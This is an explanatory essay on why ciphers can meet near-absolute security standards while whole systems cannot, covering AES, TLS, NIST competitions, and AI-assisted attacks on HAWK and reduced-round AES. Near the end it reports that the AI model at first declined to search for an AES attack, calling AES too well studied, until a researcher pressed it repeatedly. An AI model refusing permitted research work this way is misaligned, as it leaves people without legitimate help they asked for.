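# Why ciphers can be held to near-absolute security standards and whole systems cannot, and what this means for AI

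## What is a cryptographic primitive, and what standard is it held to?

A cryptographic primitive is a small, fully specified algorithm that engineers use as a building block for secure systems. One kind is the cipher, which turns a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) and back. Other kinds include hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and signature schemes, which let a reader check who signed a document and that nobody has altered it since. A handful of these algorithms protect most of the world's web traffic, bank transfers and software updates.

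Cryptographers judge primitives by a standard that nobody applies to a web browser or a payment network. They consider a cipher broken once somebody describes an attack that would take less work than trying every key, even if all the computers on Earth could never carry it out.

### One web connection, four layers

People often run together the primitive, the protocol, the implementation and the system. An encrypted web connection contains all four.

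A protocol is a set of rules for which messages two computers exchange, in what order, and which primitives they apply to them. Browsers load secure web pages using a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). In the TLS "handshake", the browser and server agree on a fresh secret key, and the server proves its identity. The "record layer" then encrypts the traffic with that key. The goal of TLS, according to its current specification, the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9846* (2026), is a channel that stays secure even if an attacker completely controls the network between the browser and server.

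The two computers choose their primitives during the handshake. Mail servers also use TLS, and the email headers in the IETF's *AUTH48* (2026) thread record what two of them chose in April 2026. They used AES with a 128-bit key as the cipher, in a mode called GCM that also detects tampering, and SHA-256 as the hash function. They derived a shared secret over an open line with a key-exchange algorithm called X25519, and the receiving server signed its side of the exchange with a scheme called ECDSA.

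An implementation is the code or chip that carries out the algorithms and the protocol. It can have flaws even when the algorithms and protocol are correct. In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1997) gave the example of Netscape, an early web browser whose security was broken because of a bug in its random-number generator. Keys drawn from a faulty generator are easier to guess, however good the cipher is.

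The system is everything that must work for the security goal to hold: primitives, protocol, code, hardware, configuration and people. For a connection to a bank's website, that includes the companies that certify which key belongs to which site, the administrator who guards the server's signing key, and the customer who must notice whether the address in the browser is the bank's or a near copy. Schneier called security a chain that a single weak link can break, and thought the algorithms were the easy part.

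### Keys, rounds and bits

In his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a cipher as a machine with controls. A message goes in, an encrypted message comes out, and the key is the setting of the controls. In the cipher AES-128, the key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible settings.

An attacker can defeat any such machine by trying the settings one after another until the output makes sense. Cryptographers call this a generic attack because it doesn't depend on how the cipher works inside. Hash functions have generic attacks too. For a function with a 256-bit fingerprint, finding an input with a given fingerprint takes about 2^256 attempts. Finding any two inputs with the same fingerprint takes only about 2^128, because each new attempt can match any of the earlier ones.

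A primitive has a security level of k bits if the best known attack on it takes about 2^k operations, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2020) illustrates the scale with the Bitcoin network, whose miners at the time ran about 2^74 hash computations every ten minutes. At that rate, they would need about 270 billion (2^38) years to run 2^128 computations.

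No security level of this kind is absolute. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy, in which an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext, requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. In practice, the key must be as long as the traffic. A web connection protects megabytes with a 128-bit key, so it can have only what cryptographers call computational security. Gagliardoni (2017) explains in *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* that an adversary with enough resources can always break a computationally secure scheme in theory, but would need an unreasonable amount of time or equipment. Even computational security rests on assumptions. For X25519 and ECDSA, cryptographers assume that a mathematical problem is hard, but a large quantum computer would make it easy. For AES and SHA-256, they have no reduction to a well-known problem and rely on the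 record of failed attempts to beat the generic attack.

Most of those attempts target versions of a cipher or hash function with fewer rounds than the full design. A round is one pass of the scrambling step that the algorithm repeats. AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Too few rounds leave patterns between input and output that an analyst can exploit. By Aumasson's account, a 2018 attack on five rounds of AES needs about three million chosen messages and a similar number of encryptions, well within reach of an ordinary computer. The best attack he lists on seven rounds of AES-128 takes 2^99 encryptions, 2^97 chosen messages and 2^100 bytes of storage, while all the hard drives shipped in 2016 held about 2^72 bytes.

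The security margin is the number of rounds that the standard specifies minus the number that the best attack reaches. For AES-128 in that survey, it is three rounds out of ten.

### What the attacker may know and ask for

A security claim means little without assumptions about what the attacker can do. A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to be able to see, ask for and compute, and cryptographers choose assumptions that give the attacker a lot of power.

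Kerckhoffs's principle, the oldest concession cryptographers make to the attacker, is that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It dates from 1883, when the language professor Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for army ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By "system" he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, which many officers have to carry and any of them might lose. Correspondents can replace a compromised key far more easily than an army can replace its equipment. Shannon adopted the same assumption and called it "pessimistic and hence safe", but also realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. TLS follows the principle. The specifications of the protocol and its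 primitives are public, and the secrecy of the traffic depends on the keys.

Kerckhoffs also rejected the view, held by some authorities, that a cipher need only resist for the three or four hours that battlefield orders matter. He argued that some messages, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, keep their value much longer, and that an enemy who solves one message can instantly read every other message under the same key.

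Modern designers assume a much stronger attacker. In the chosen-plaintext model, the attacker can have any messages he likes encrypted under a secret key, but sees only the messages and their ciphertexts. He then tries to recover the key, or merely to show that the cipher behaves differently from a random scrambler. The chosen-ciphertext model, which Aumasson describes as the established one for ciphers like AES, also lets him ask for decryptions. A real attacker can choose some of the messages encrypted over a web connection, since a hostile page can make a browser send text of his choosing to another site, but he can't get 2^97 messages encrypted this way.

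Cryptographers assume so much power for the attacker mainly because a cipher that withstands a strong attacker also withstands every weaker one, so nobody has to work out exactly how weak the real one is. The designer of a primitive could hardly work that out anyway, because other people will use it in ways the designer never sees. For instance, Aumasson points out that engineers sometimes build hash functions out of ciphers. "Known-key" attacks, in which the attacker already holds the key, then become relevant, though they sound absurd for a cipher. Another reason is that security systems stay in use for a long time. Schneier expected any comprehensive one to last five years or more, with no chance of an upgrade in the field, and advised designers to assume that their adversaries are better than they are.

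A threat model gives the attacker generous powers, but it also has to define their limits. In 2009 cryptanalysts published an attack on the full 14 rounds of AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 operations, far fewer than the 2^256 needed to try every key. The attack requires data encrypted under four different keys with a special mathematical relation to one another. A sound protocol never produces such keys, and cryptographers still credit AES-256 with 256-bit security, meaning security against an attacker who faces a single, randomly chosen secret key.

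### Two senses of "broken"

The standard for a primitive is that, within its stated threat model, no attack should take fewer operations than the generic one. A break is any attack that violates this standard or another claim by the primitive's designers, whether or not anyone could run it. For example, a way to match a 256-bit fingerprint in 2^230 operations instead of 2^256 would be a break, although performing 2^230 operations is physically impossible.

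Aumasson illustrates how strict the standard is with a hypothetical attack on AES. The attacker sends 2^100 chosen messages to a box and performs 2^80 operations using 2^70 units of memory. He then guesses whether the box contains AES or a random scrambler, and is right 50.1 per cent of the time. Aumasson thinks academic cryptographers would agree that AES was broken, even though the attacker has learned no key and read no message.

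AES-128 falls slightly short of the standard if the standard is taken literally. The biclique attack recovers the key of the full ten-round cipher in 2^126.18 operations, about 3.5 times fewer than the generic 2^128, but the attacker needs 2^88 pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. Aumasson considers the attack more demanding of resources in practice than simply trying keys, and other researchers have extended the technique to every cipher that works by repeated rounds. Cryptographers therefore treat it as a refinement of exhaustive search more than as a flaw in AES. They leave it out when they calculate the security margin and still call AES-128 a 128-bit cipher, so in practice the standard tolerates small shortfalls.

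Outside the field, "broken" usually means that somebody can read the messages. Schneier (2000) distinguished this from an academic break in his newsletter, after the US standards institute NIST had chosen a cipher called Rijndael to become AES over candidates that included one he had co-designed. He described a hypothetical attack on Rijndael that takes 2^100 steps, which would be an academic break but useless to an eavesdropper. He expected someone to find an academic attack within five years, but believed that nobody would ever find one that exposed real traffic. He therefore had "serious academic reservations" about the cipher but no engineering ones. Two decades later, Aumasson noted that the five-year forecast had not come true.

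Because one word covers both senses, Aumasson proposes four grades for a primitive, according to the best attack on it.

| Grade | Best attack | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzed | Exploits internal structure but costs more than the generic attack | 128-bit key in time 2^100, with memory 2^80 | None |
| Attacked | Beats the generic attack on paper; impossible to run | 256-bit key in time 2^220 | None |
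| Wounded | Beats the generic attack; further progress could make it practical | Key in time 2^100 | Perhaps a new algorithm |
| Broken | Someone could run it now or soon | Key in time 2^80 | A new algorithm |

He uses "broken" in the engineer's sense. A cipher in the second row has been broken in the academic sense, but on his scale its users don't need to do anything.

Schneier in 2000 considered an attack taking 2^100 steps useless in practice, while Aumasson in 2020 considered one dangerous unless it also needed a great deal of memory. The practical standard shifts as computing gets cheaper, so anyone who relies on it has to forecast hardware prices and an attacker's budget decades ahead. I think the main advantage of the academic standard is that it needs no such forecast, because it compares one count of operations with another.

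Aumasson objects that comparing an attack that takes 2^200 operations with one that takes 2^256 doesn't help much in judging risk, since both are equally impossible.

### The contrast with whole systems

People who protect whole systems hold them to a lower standard. In the same newsletter, Schneier described business security as risk management. Visa cannot rule out card fraud, so it sets its fees to cover the losses, and shops do the same with theft. A company with a network to defend makes attacks harder, watches for those that succeed and insures itself against the rest. Cryptographers, by contrast, worry even about attacks on AES that would take longer than the sun will last. Some people who work on AI safety want developers to meet the cryptographer's standard, and whether that is feasible depends on why ciphers can meet it. If the reason is mainly cryptographers' habits of mind, AI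 developers could learn them. But a cipher is also tiny, exactly specified, and easy to test and strengthen, and people around the world share the work of examining it. If those properties are the main reason, good habits alone will not be enough for AI to meet the standard, and developers would have to find out which components of an AI system, if any, have the same properties.

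## Why is it cheap to make a cipher far stronger than any attacker?

Ciphers may be held to a high standard partly because strengthening them takes the user little extra work. Someone who encrypts a message already knows the key and runs the cipher once. An attacker who tries every key runs it once per guess, so each extra key bit doubles the attacker's work but barely changes the user's.

Few other defences work this way. Making a safe door twice as thick roughly doubles the time a burglar needs to drill through it, but the owner also has to pay for twice as much steel.

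### What each side pays for a longer key

AES-128 runs 10 rounds and AES-256 runs 14. A cipher's speed is inversely proportional to its number of rounds, as Aumasson notes, so AES-256 takes the user 40 per cent more work per message. An attacker trying keys faces 2^256 of them instead of 2^128, which is 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) times as many. Each added key bit doubles the attacker's work and adds an average of about 0.3 per cent to the user's. The user also has to store 16 more bytes of key.

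A stronger cipher is sometimes also faster. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key, in 1977 and later replaced it with AES. In the late 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. As a stopgap, many organisations moved to Triple DES, which runs DES three times with two or three keys and takes about three times as long. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, report a laptop test in which AES-128 ran six times faster than Triple DES, which implies that it is about twice as fast as the original DES, with a key 72 bits longer. They attribute the gain to a design better suited to software.

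### A worked example: the Bitcoin network

Bitcoin miners run what is probably the largest brute-force search in the world. Their machines compute SHA-256 over and over, looking for an output with a rare pattern. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), they averaged 1,038 exahashes a second in the second half of November 2026, or about 1.04 × 10^21 hashes a second. Suppose an attacker could test keys at that rate:

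- 2^128 keys is about 3.4 × 10^38 keys.
- At 1.04 × 10^21 keys a second, they take about 3.3 × 10^17 seconds.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the search takes about 10^10 years.

Ten billion years is about three-quarters of the age of the universe. The example overstates the attacker's abilities, because mining chips can't test AES keys and he would first have to build an equally large fleet of chips that can. Repeating the calculation for other key lengths shows how quickly the time grows.

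| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 19 minutes |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 39 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10 billion years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.5 × 10^48 years |

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer whom Aumasson quotes, compared the difference between searching for an 80-bit key and a 128-bit key to the difference between a mission to Mars and a mission to Alpha Centauri. He saw no practical difference between 192 and 256 bits, since both searches are impossible.

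One reason to choose 256 bits is that computing power grows. Bitcoin miners computed about 2^79 hashes every ten minutes in November 2026, against Aumasson's figure of 2^74 at the start of 2020, which is five doublings in seven years. At that pace they would need another 33 doublings, or about 46 years, before they could run 2^128 operations in a single year. The pace may well not hold. A Turkish news report, *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede* (2026), put the network's rate in late November 8 per cent below its level a year earlier, because a falling Bitcoin price had made old machines unprofitable. But a designer who chooses 256 bits doesn't have to guess, because even if the doublings continued, the extra 128 bits would put off the danger by more than 170 years.

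Another reason is that attackers can have many targets. Aumasson points out that an attacker trying to find any one of M 128-bit keys needs only about 2^128/M operations. With a million keys as targets, the Bitcoin-sized search would take about 10,000 years instead of ten billion. With a trillion, it would take under four days, provided that every key has encrypted some identical block of text and that checking each guess against a trillion ciphertexts takes no extra time. These assumptions favor the attacker, but a popular cipher does have a very large number of keys in use. With 256-bit keys, an attacker with a trillion targets still needs about 2^216 operations.

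### Why rounds matter as well as keys

A longer key slows down an attacker who tries keys one by one, but not one who has found a pattern in the cipher. The cipher used in newspaper puzzles, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1 possible keys, or about 2^88. The Bitcoin network would need four and a half days to try them all. A patient reader with a pencil can solve a page of it in an evening by counting letters, because the most common letter in the coded text probably stands for E.

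Modern designs can have shortcuts too. Some public-key schemes use mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and Aumasson mentions a family of these curves whose security fell from 128 bits to 59. At the Bitcoin network's rate, 2^59 operations take less than a millisecond.

Designers add extra rounds to guard against such shortcuts, because the work required by the known attacks grows very quickly with the number of rounds. The 2018 attack that takes about 2^21.5 encryptions on five rounds of AES takes 2^80 on six and 2^146 on seven, which is slower than trying every 128-bit key. Each added round multiplied the work of this attack by about 2^60, while a round adds only a tenth to the running time of AES-128. The work rises even faster for ChaCha, another cipher common in TLS. Its best attacks take 2^16 operations on five rounds, about 2^116 on six and about 2^238 on seven, and the full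 cipher has 20 rounds.

Adding a round strengthens a cipher less predictably than adding a key bit, though. Each key bit doubles a brute-force search as a matter of arithmetic, but the claim that each round multiplies the work of an attack rests on the attacks people have found so far, and a different technique can do better. On seven rounds of AES-128, for example, the best attack in Aumasson's survey takes 2^99 encryptions, not 2^146. Designers therefore leave a security margin, although they disagree about how wide it should be.

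With a longer key, slower attacks also count as breaks. An attack that takes 2^200 operations would not break AES-128, but it would break AES-256, which is meant to require about 2^256. This is one reason AES-256 has four more rounds than AES-128.

### What encryption costs to run

Many server processors have an instruction that performs one AES round on a 16-byte block. If a processor can start one of these instructions per clock cycle, AES-128 takes 10 cycles per block, or about 0.6 cycles per byte, and AES-256 takes 14 cycles per block, or about 0.9 per byte. A core running at three billion cycles a second could then encrypt 4.8 gigabytes a second with AES-128 and 3.4 with AES-256.

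On these figures, a busy server that sends one gigabyte of encrypted data every second would spend about a fifth of one core on AES-128, or under a third of one core on AES-256. On a machine with 32 cores, either is less than 1 per cent of capacity. This is a best case, because real software also has to set up keys, move data in and out of memory and detect tampering, and the TLS handshake uses slower public-key algorithms. But the choice between 10 and 14 rounds affects only the time spent on AES, which is small.

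### How reuse spreads the fixed cost

Designing a cipher and getting experts to attack it costs the same whether one company uses the result or the whole world does. For AES, NIST's own spending is the best-documented part of that cost. The yearly figures from Leech and colleagues add up to about $14 million by the end of 2001, when AES became a standard, and about $58 million by 2017, both in 2017 dollars. If only a billion devices use AES, $58 million comes to six cents per device. Outside cryptographers also put a lot of time into AES, including 13 person-years from the US National Security Agency by one estimate. Even if the true cost was ten times NIST's, it would be under a dollar per device.

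NIST commissioned the study to find out what its spending had achieved. In early 2018 Leech and colleagues surveyed organisations that use encryption and companies that build it into products, asking what they would have had to pay if NIST had never run the AES programme. In their hypothetical scenario, different industries adopt different ciphers for about nine years. Users run slower encryption, maintain several ciphers at once and suffer more breaches, while manufacturers spend more time testing whether their products work together.

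Leech and colleagues received 169 responses, but only 74 had enough numbers to put a value on the benefits. For those 74, they estimated avoided costs of $875 million against NIST's costs of $31 million, a ratio of 28.6 to 1, with both sums discounted to 1996 at 7 per cent a year.

They then used a statistical model, based on industry and type of organisation, to estimate benefits for the other 95 respondents, which raised the ratio to 70.2 to 1. Next they scaled up the benefits by employment in the seven sectors with at least ten respondents each. If the respondents employed a tenth of a sector's workers, they multiplied the benefits by ten. This gave a total of $250.6 billion and a ratio of 1,976 to 1. NIST featured that ratio when it announced the study, and its director called the return outstanding.

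The first ratio, 28.6, is much more believable than the last. It fits comfortably among the benefit-to-cost ratios NIST had earlier calculated for 23 of its projects, the highest of which was 113. The last ratio relies on a national total, about half of which ($124.4 billion) is extrapolated from thirteen health care respondents with less than half a per cent of the sector's workers. Leech and colleagues multiplied an estimate of $555 million by 224, so one untypical hospital group could move the national figure by billions.

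Even the first ratio has weaknesses. NIST paid for the study, its chief cybersecurity adviser wrote a note to go with the invitations, and the respondents were volunteers guessing what would have happened without AES. The costs include only NIST's spending. Leech and colleagues reply that counting other contributions, such as the National Security Agency's, would hardly change the result. They also say they chose the lower estimate wherever they could, for instance by assuming that a world without AES would have had just one extra cipher to support.

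The study's larger limitation in explaining why ciphers can be so strong is that many of these benefits come from companies agreeing on one cipher. A common cipher with a smaller security margin would also have spared them from supporting several. Although the study is good evidence that sharing one design is worth many times the cost of reviewing it, it is therefore only weak evidence about how strong that design needs to be.

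### Why replacing a primitive is expensive

Replacing a cipher can be expensive even when running it takes very little computation. Private companies in the same survey began adopting AES in their data centres in 2010 on average, and finished in 2014, thirteen years after it became a standard. Banks were slower. Even the move from DES to Triple DES, which kept the same basic algorithm and lengthened the key, required changing every device that handled a customer's PIN, every program that passed the keys along and every database that stored them. In 2008 the upgrade cost between $700 and $2,000 per cash machine.

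Governments now face a larger replacement, because a large quantum computer would be able to break X25519, ECDSA and similar public-key algorithms. Agencies are moving to "post-quantum" algorithms designed to resist such a computer. The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that this would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The figure excludes national security systems, as well as the costs to state governments and private companies. Much of the money would go on replacing equipment that can't run the new algorithms, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, which also quotes the officials' warning of a "high, but expected, level of uncertainty". In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to move faster, and his budget director issued the memorandum that puts the order into effect, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum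 Cryptography* (Vought, 2026).

The $7.1 billion is roughly a hundred times what NIST spent on AES in 22 years. When replacement is this expensive, spare strength is well worth having. A quantum computer would also speed up the search for an AES key, but a NIST report cited by Leech and colleagues concludes that doubling the key length would be enough to compensate. AES-256 already has twice the key length of AES-128, and it uses four more rounds.

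### Five conditions for an affordable absolute standard

A rough formula puts these costs together. Suppose that designing and reviewing a primitive costs F, and that N users share it for T years. Each user pays r a year to run it and S to replace it at the end. Each user's cost per year is then

F / (N × T) + r + S / T

An absolute standard is practical if this sum stays small even when the primitive is far stronger than any attacker. Five conditions make that possible.

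1. The specification is small and fixed. This keeps F down. Someone reviewing AES studies one round and the rules for repeating it, and an attack that failed twenty years ago is still evidence about the same algorithm today. If the design changed every month, reviewers would have to keep starting again.

2. Many people reuse the same design. This makes N large. A company that wanted a cipher of its own with as much scrutiny as AES would have to pay the whole of F.

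3. Strength grows much faster than cost. This keeps r small. The owner of a safe can stay ahead of a rich burglar only by spending more and more on steel, whereas a cipher's user can stay ahead of every computer on Earth for 40 per cent more rounds.

4. Outsiders can check a break. Review is worth paying for only if people can tell when an attack has succeeded. In the late 1990s the company RSA Security ran public contests to crack DES, and anyone could test a claimed key by decrypting the message with it. For attacks too expensive to run, other cryptographers can check the reasoning and count the operations. Designers can therefore accept help from strangers, many of whom work for nothing, without having to trust them.

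5. Users seldom need to change it. This makes T large, which lowers both the yearly share of F and the yearly cost of replacement. It also depends on the third condition, because a design with plenty of spare strength can survive faster computers and better attacks.

These conditions make it easy to build a strong cipher, but someone still has to choose to do so. DES was small, fixed, widely used and easy to test in public, and a longer key would have required little extra computation. But the standard specified a 56-bit key, and banks have been paying to replace DES since the 1990s.

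## How is confidence in a primitive earned, and how often does it fail?

People trust AES because skilled cryptanalysts have attacked it since the late 1990s and published how far they got. Nobody has proved that it is secure. A proof would have to rule out every possible shortcut for breaking it, including those no one has thought of yet, and nobody knows how to do that.

A failed attack is good evidence that a cipher is secure only if the attackers were competent and tried hard. The absence of published attacks on a cipher that a company invented last year and kept to itself is therefore weak evidence, because outside experts have had no chance to study it.

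A calculation with invented numbers shows how surviving public review raises confidence in a design. Suppose that 30 per cent of new designs have a fatal flaw, and that a year of public review has a 40 per cent chance of finding it. After two years, 36 per cent of the flawed designs remain undetected, and they make up 13 per cent of the surviving designs. After ten years, they make up about 0.3 per cent. In practice confidence grows more slowly, because reviewers find the easy flaws first. A new technique can also expose flaws that earlier reviewers had almost no chance of seeing.

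### What a security proof adds

Designers of public-key schemes usually supply a security proof too. Most of these proofs are reductions, which show that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method to solve some mathematical problem. If the problem is hard, the scheme is secure. Several recent schemes rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A reduction helps because many more people may have worked on the problem than on the scheme. But cryptographers believe the problem is hard because many people have tried and failed to solve it, just as they believe AES is secure because many people have tried and failed to break it.

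Sometimes the mathematical problem a scheme relies on turns out to be easier than the designers assumed. HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that a team of ten cryptographers submitted to NIST. In 2024, other researchers broke the problem that HAWK originally relied on, and the team amended its definition (van Gent and Pulles, 2025, *HAWK*).

A security proof can contain a mistake. KINDI, an earlier candidate for exchanging secret keys, leaves out a standard check during decryption because its designers believed they had proved it unnecessary. Their proof relied on a lemma that only one ciphertext decrypts to any given shared key. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) reports that the lemma is false. An attacker can make small changes to a ciphertext, watch whether the receiver still arrives at the same shared key, and gradually work out the receiver's secret key.

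A correct proof can also describe something other than what people build. The design of DAGS, another candidate, calls for three independent random functions. Its specification uses the same hash function for all three and doesn't require programmers to keep them separate, so a programmer can follow it exactly and still leak the information that the design was meant to hide. HAWK's specification claimed some extra security properties based on a published analysis, but Dao (2026) refuted the claim in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. The definitions of several of those properties let an attacker choose the public key he registers, and HAWK's reference code barely checks whether a key is valid.

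Reviewers therefore need to check the proofs too. In December 2025, Liu asked cryptographers on NIST's behalf to look for errors in the candidates' proofs as well as for attacks (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

### How an open competition works

NIST gets much of this review by running competitions. It used the format for AES in the late 1990s and has since used it for hash functions, for lightweight ciphers that run on small devices, and for post-quantum algorithms. The current competition for extra post-quantum signatures, which HAWK entered, works like this:

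1. NIST publishes a call for proposals. The call for extra signatures went out in 2022.

2. Teams submit a complete specification and working code, often with an analysis of how much work the best attack would take. NIST publishes everything.

3. Anyone can attack the candidates. NIST posts all relevant comments in full, and much of the argument takes place on a public mailing list. Researchers can publish the attacks they find, and entrants have an obvious reason to examine their rivals.

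4. NIST drops some candidates and explains its choices in a report. The surviving teams can submit changes, which NIST calls "tweaks", and another round begins. In NIST's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024), the agency expected the second round to take 12 to 18 months. It took 18, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) included HAWK among the nine.

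5. NIST selects one or more winners, drafts a standard, invites public comments and publishes the final version. The last steps are slow too. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* concerned a process that had begun in 2016, and the agency expected to need about two more years to finish the standard.

Tweaks to a scheme complicate the evidence for its security, because an attack that failed against last year's version may not have been tried on this year's. Liu asked reviewers to pay particular attention to schemes that had changed significantly.

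### How many candidates fail

Fluri and colleagues collected 183 candidates from NIST's first four competitions, leaving out the winners other than AES. NIST dropped 108 of them in the first round, some because they were slow or unattractive, but many because they were insecure. For 47 of the 183, there is a published attack that an ordinary researcher could run. Another four have practical attacks that take too long for the benchmark the team was building. In total, 51 of the 183 candidates, or 28 per cent, have a practical attack.

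The true share of insecure designs must be higher, since cryptanalysts have little reason to study a candidate after NIST rejects it. Adding the missing winners would lower the figure slightly.

All but one of the 47 broken designs left in the first or second round. The exception was SIKE, a key-exchange scheme based on elliptic curves. Its basic design had been public since 2011, and it had reached the fourth round of the post-quantum competition by 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovers its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) cites SIKE as a scheme that was broken in an hour on a laptop.

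Rainbow, one of the four with slower attacks, was a signature scheme from 2005 and a finalist in the same competition. Also in 2022, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a key for its smallest proposed version in a weekend. The competition did its job, since neither scheme had become a NIST standard. But NIST had kept both in the competition for years, and there was little warning that either would collapse.

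Widely deployed primitives have also failed, but more gradually. MD5, a hash function published in 1992, was once used across the internet. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found collisions (two inputs with the same output) in its core component, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found them in the full function. In 2005 Wang and two co-authors published an attack on its successor, SHA-1, but it needed more computation than they could run. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first public SHA-1 collision in 2017.

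In both cases users had at least eight years' warning. Many ignored it, partly because replacing a primitive is expensive. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, used a Microsoft certificate that had been forged with an MD5 collision more than five years after Wang's result.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview, one of its language models. By then, HAWK had been in the third round for two and a half months.

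HAWK's secret key is a set of arrows that generates a lattice. The public key gives the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, but not their directions. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find a set of arrows that fits the public key. The hardest step in the best earlier attack was a search for the shortest arrow in a smaller lattice of β dimensions. That search is commonly estimated to take 2^(0.292β) operations, so reducing β makes it much faster. HAWK's designers put β at 452 for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, which gives 2^132 operations.

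Van Gent and Ludo Pulles, a member of the HAWK team, had shown in 2025 that an attacker who knew an unexpected symmetry of HAWK's lattice could halve the dimension of the problem. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

Mythos Preview found a way to attack HAWK. HAWK does its arithmetic with numbers built from a root of unity, ζ, which gives 1 when multiplied by itself enough times. Replacing every ζ with −ζ leaves the rules of the arithmetic unchanged. The attack looks for V = B⁻¹τ(B), where B is the secret key and τ is this replacement. V measures how the replacement changes the key.

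An attacker can't calculate V directly, because he doesn't know B. But Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that V satisfies two sets of linear equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest arrows. Because this lattice has an unusually regular shape, the attacker can find V with searches in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for HAWK-512. V then gives him the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles's method needs to recover a working key. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used only the symmetry that replaces ζ with 1/ζ.

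| Version | Dimensions per search | Cost of one search | Total cost in logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | Not given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

Anthropic puts the work previously needed to break HAWK-256 at 2^64 instead of 2^62, and describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The totals in the last column fall by less, from 150 bits to 108 and from 288 to 182. The new totals are upper limits because they allow for the millions of searches the attack might need in the worst case. Using the HAWK designers' rules of thumb, Straznickas and Weis estimate about 2^81 and 2^147, which is close to half the original bits.

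Even so, nobody can forge signatures with the full-sized versions today. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a challenge. Straznickas and Weis recovered two of its keys, each within a few hours on a 96-core server, and confirmed that the keys produced valid signatures. They haven't tried HAWK-512.

Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

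Most of the attack's components were already known. It uses van Gent and Pulles's method and a search algorithm that Léo Ducas, another member of the HAWK team, published in 2023. Straznickas and Weis say AI assistance makes it harder to credit such components properly, and they thank the team for helping them do so.

Reviewers already had doubts about HAWK. In May, NIST said a main challenge for HAWK would be its "relatively novel security assumptions", as quoted by John Preuß Mattsson in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). A month later, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues posted a separate analysis, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026).

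HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but small keys were one of its main attractions. Ars Technica reported the attack in *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026), the day after Anthropic's announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, updated in October, lists HAWK as withdrawn by its team.

### The attacks on AES and LEA

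Anthropic's second result is an attack on AES-128 cut down from ten rounds to seven. It improves on an earlier meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker precomputes a huge table of intermediate results and then looks for matches. One stage of the earlier attack required trying 256 possible values and looking up each one. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but time saved elsewhere makes up for this, and Anthropic estimates that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

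This does not endanger AES. The best earlier attack on seven rounds took about 2^99 operations, and a speed-up of that size reduces this to about 2^90. The attacker would also first need to get the defender to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 1,200 years even at the speed of the whole Bitcoin network. Like earlier attacks, this one reaches only seven rounds, so AES-128 still has a security margin of three rounds.

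The model at first declined to look for such an attack, on the grounds that AES was too well studied. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to aim for something worth publishing. It found the main idea three days after the last prompt. By the time it finished refining the attack, it had produced about a billion tokens (word fragments), at a cost of about $100,000.

The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They had to learn cryptography as they went, so experts might have been quicker. Nobody can confirm the attack by running it. The claimed speed-up rests on a count of its steps on paper, and a mistake in that count could shrink it.

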